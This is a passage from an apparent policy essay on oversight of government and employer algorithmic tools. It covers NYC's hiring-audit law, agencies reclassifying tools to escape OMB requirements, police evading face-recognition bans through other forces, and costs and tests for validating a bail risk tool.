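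Compliance seems to have been poor from the start. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Outsiders can't tell whether the other employers broke the law, because some may not have used such tools and employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool is covered.

The state comptroller then examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The following figures come from *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post. City staff reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential ones. The city received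 only two complaints in two years. When the auditors made 12 test calls to its complaints line, staff directed three of them correctly.

Applicants rejected by software often do not know that it was involved, a problem the comptroller stressed in a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The low number of complaints therefore does not show that applicants were content. Bail tools are less prone to this problem because a defence lawyer usually sees the printout. A face search or a tip about someone's travel patterns is more like the hiring case, because the police can leave it out of their reports.

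Illinois relies less on audits. Since January 2026, its civil rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment and required employers to give notice (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). An employer can't defend a discriminatory result by showing that it completed a form, but someone has to detect the discrimination first.

### Ways around the federal deadline

Federal agencies had a year to meet OMB's requirements, and many had already been working on similar ones from the previous administration, but the results were uneven. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reports that, before the deadline, none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment. According to FedScoop, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using Mobile Fortify, an app that matches a photographed face against a database, while the app's impact assessment was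 unfinished.

Some agencies changed what they used when the deadline arrived. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs completed the required entries for 90 high-impact uses and either withdrew four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued anything that did not meet the requirements. The Justice and Homeland Security departments, which run many of the tools that affect people's liberty, posted no update by the deadline.

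Homeland Security published its list in July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), Customs and Border Protection stopped classifying a mobile identity tool as high-impact, gave no reason and deleted what it had written about safeguards. ICE reclassified a licence plate tool as a pilot, though it had been operational since September 2025, and also deleted its safeguard entries. Small, short pilots are exempt from the requirements.

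OMB's rules also allow an agency's chief AI officer to waive a requirement, but agencies rarely did so. A waiver needs a written risk assessment, a report to OMB within 30 days and a new certification every year. Deciding that a tool is not high-impact takes documentation but no yearly renewal, so it is probably an easier way to avoid the requirements. Some of these decisions are reasonable, such as the Energy Department's reclassification of two versions of Microsoft's office chatbot at one of its laboratories. But the practice of reclassifying tools predates the current rules. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* reports that in 2024 Homeland Security first classified 33% of its AI uses as affecting safety or rights, then reduced that to 20%.

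Agencies can also complete the required forms while disclosing little about their testing. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that Congress's audit office found the required information in Homeland Security's January inventory, but that the entries gave little detail about how enforcement tools performed. In *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue that the department failed to meet even minimal standards. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that inspectors found inconsistent records of how IRS staff had checked the data behind high-impact models.

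In Canada, the main question is how many systems the rule covers. A register compiled by Joanna Redden and colleagues in 2024 listed 303 automated tools in the federal government, when departments had published only 18 impact assessments. Many of these tools need no assessment because they do not make or support administrative decisions, but it is hard to explain the whole gap that way.

### Borrowed searches

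Police have also found ways around limits on face recognition. San Francisco banned its police from using the technology in 2019, and Austin did in 2020. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that Austin officers had since asked other agencies to run at least 13 searches for them, and San Francisco officers at least five. In New Orleans, a 2022 ordinance allowed only limited searches for suspects in violent crimes. The Post reported in 2025 that a private camera network had nevertheless spent about two years sending officers live alerts about people on a watch list.

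These laws were easy to evade because they mainly controlled what a city's own police operated, so a neighbouring police force or a private group could run a search and share the result. Fargo had no ban, but a detective there also relied on a search by another force, West Fargo's police.

The bans may still have reduced use a great deal. Austin had 13 known searches in nearly four years, while Washington County, Oregon, which has fewer people, had more than 1,000 a year. The true number in Austin could be higher, since officers had a strong reason not to record a forbidden search. A rule that barred the use of any face match without a record of who ran the search would be harder to evade than one that covered only ownership of the software.

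### Systems that agencies cancelled

Checks before deployment matter more when agencies are slow to drop tools that don't work. In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Joanna Redden, Jessica Brand and colleagues studied 61 automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled. Common reasons included doubts about effectiveness, legal challenges, and criticism from journalists, campaigners and the people affected. The study shows that agencies often learned of serious problems after they had begun using a system on the public. It covers only paused or cancelled systems, so it can't show what share of bad systems stay in use.

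The tools in this field lasted a long time:

| Tool | In use | Approximate years |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's old bail tool | 2003–2019 | 16 |
| PredPol in Los Angeles | 2011–2020 | 8 |
| OxRec in the Netherlands | 2018–2026 | 7 |
| ICE's Hurricane Score | 2019–2026 | 7 |
| Chicago's Strategic Subject List | 2013–2019 | 6 |

The Hurricane Score rated, on a scale of one to five, how likely noncitizens were to abscond while immigration officials processed their cases. ICE retired it in 2026, after OMB's deadline had passed, but did not explain why, so OMB's rule may or may not have been the reason.

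These are prominent cases, and a tool that an agency dropped after three months would attract less attention. They still matter for Gans's argument for quick adoption, which depends on users dropping a tool soon after it proves harmful. If an agency takes seven years to drop one, a bad choice does more harm and the argument for checking first becomes stronger.

### What the requirements cost

Delaying a good tool hurts people. In the Utah trial, showing judges the PSA raised release without cash bail by six percentage points. In a similar court with 5,000 hearings a year, a one-year wait would mean about 300 fewer people going home without paying bail. In Dane County, where the tool had no overall effect on decisions, the same wait would have made almost no difference. Nobody knew in advance what effect the tool would have in either place.

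Local validation is hardest for small counties. Suppose about 30% of released people fail at each score, and a county wants to know each rate to within five percentage points. It would need about 320 released people per score, or more than 1,900 for a six-point scale. A county with 5,000 hearings a year would reach that number within a year. One that holds 200 hearings a year and releases three-quarters of the defendants would need about 13 years. Small counties could pool their records, but they would have to assume that their defendants and courts are alike.

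Approval costs also favour large vendors. If approval costs $500,000, a company with 100 client counties spends $5,000 per county, while one with five spends $100,000. The smaller company may leave the market, and then a fault in the larger one's product affects more places. The EU tries to limit this effect with simpler paperwork and special caps on fines, which now extend to companies with fewer than 750 employees, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). These measures help competition, but a small vendor's mistake can also put someone in jail.

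Some requirements depend on staff that an agency may not have. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that a technology official at the US Agriculture Department no longer thinks the department can keep a person involved in every AI-assisted step. A court with two assessors could face the same problem. If a rule requires a reviewer whom the agency can't afford, someone will probably sign off on the output without reviewing it.

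Rules that require domain expertise also have to say who counts as an expert. OMB requires only that the independent reviewer work for the agency and have had no part in developing the tool. The Partnership on AI wants a much broader audit body, including statisticians, lawyers, judges, public defenders and people who have been in prison. Neither a job title nor a broad membership guarantees that someone will check for the right problems. PATTERN had an expert committee but still went into use with incorrect points in its scoring tables. A court clerk might know how the software records missed hearings but be unable to check calibration.

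Tasks are probably easier to specify than credentials. A rule could require someone to run 200 invented cases through the finished software, trace 50 recorded missed hearings back to the original files, and compare predicted with actual failure rates. Each task produces a result that another person can reproduce. Someone who knows the courts still has to choose the tasks, because a fixed list will miss problems its writers did not foresee. The Partnership's members also had good reason to fear standards that are easy to meet.

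### Three hurdles for one bail tool

Dane County's version of the PSA is a useful test case for these proposals because researchers later learned so much about it. The table compares what three requirements would probably have revealed: the Partnership on AI's list, a simple check against the county's old cases, and proof of benefit, like that proposed by Tutt or by Wang and colleagues.

| Problem in Dane County | Partnership's list | Check on old cases | Proof of benefit |
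|---|---|---|---|
| The score counts arrests, not crimes | Yes | No | Only if the trial measured something else |
| Missed hearings rose only modestly with the score | Yes, in a local audit | Yes | Not directly |
| The framework recommended cash bail far more often than the commissioner ordered it | Probably, in a review of thresholds | Yes | Possibly |
| The commissioner distrusted the list of violent offences | Possibly, if somebody asked him | No | No |
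| Seeing the score did not improve outcomes | No | No | Yes |

Applying the Partnership's list of requirements reveals the most problems, but it would also have kept the PSA out of detention decisions everywhere, including in Utah. The tool meets some of the requirements, since it gives separate scores for missed court appearances and new arrests and its point values are public.

The check on old cases is the most useful requirement for the effort it takes. Before the first hearing, staff could have scored several hundred people whom the court had already released and counted how many at each score missed court. They could also have applied the framework to a sample of all defendants to see how much harsher its recommendations were than the commissioner's decisions. Officials could then have decided whether they wanted such a policy. Decision dependency would still have limited what the check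 could show.

Only a trial could have shown that the printout did not improve outcomes, and a trial requires using the tool on real defendants. A rule that requires proof of benefit therefore needs an exception for trials. The exception should be narrower than OMB's exemption for pilots and should require a comparison group, an end date and a published result. Dane County's trial had a comparison group, but its results took years to appear. The rule would also have to specify, before a trial begins, which result would end the tool's use.
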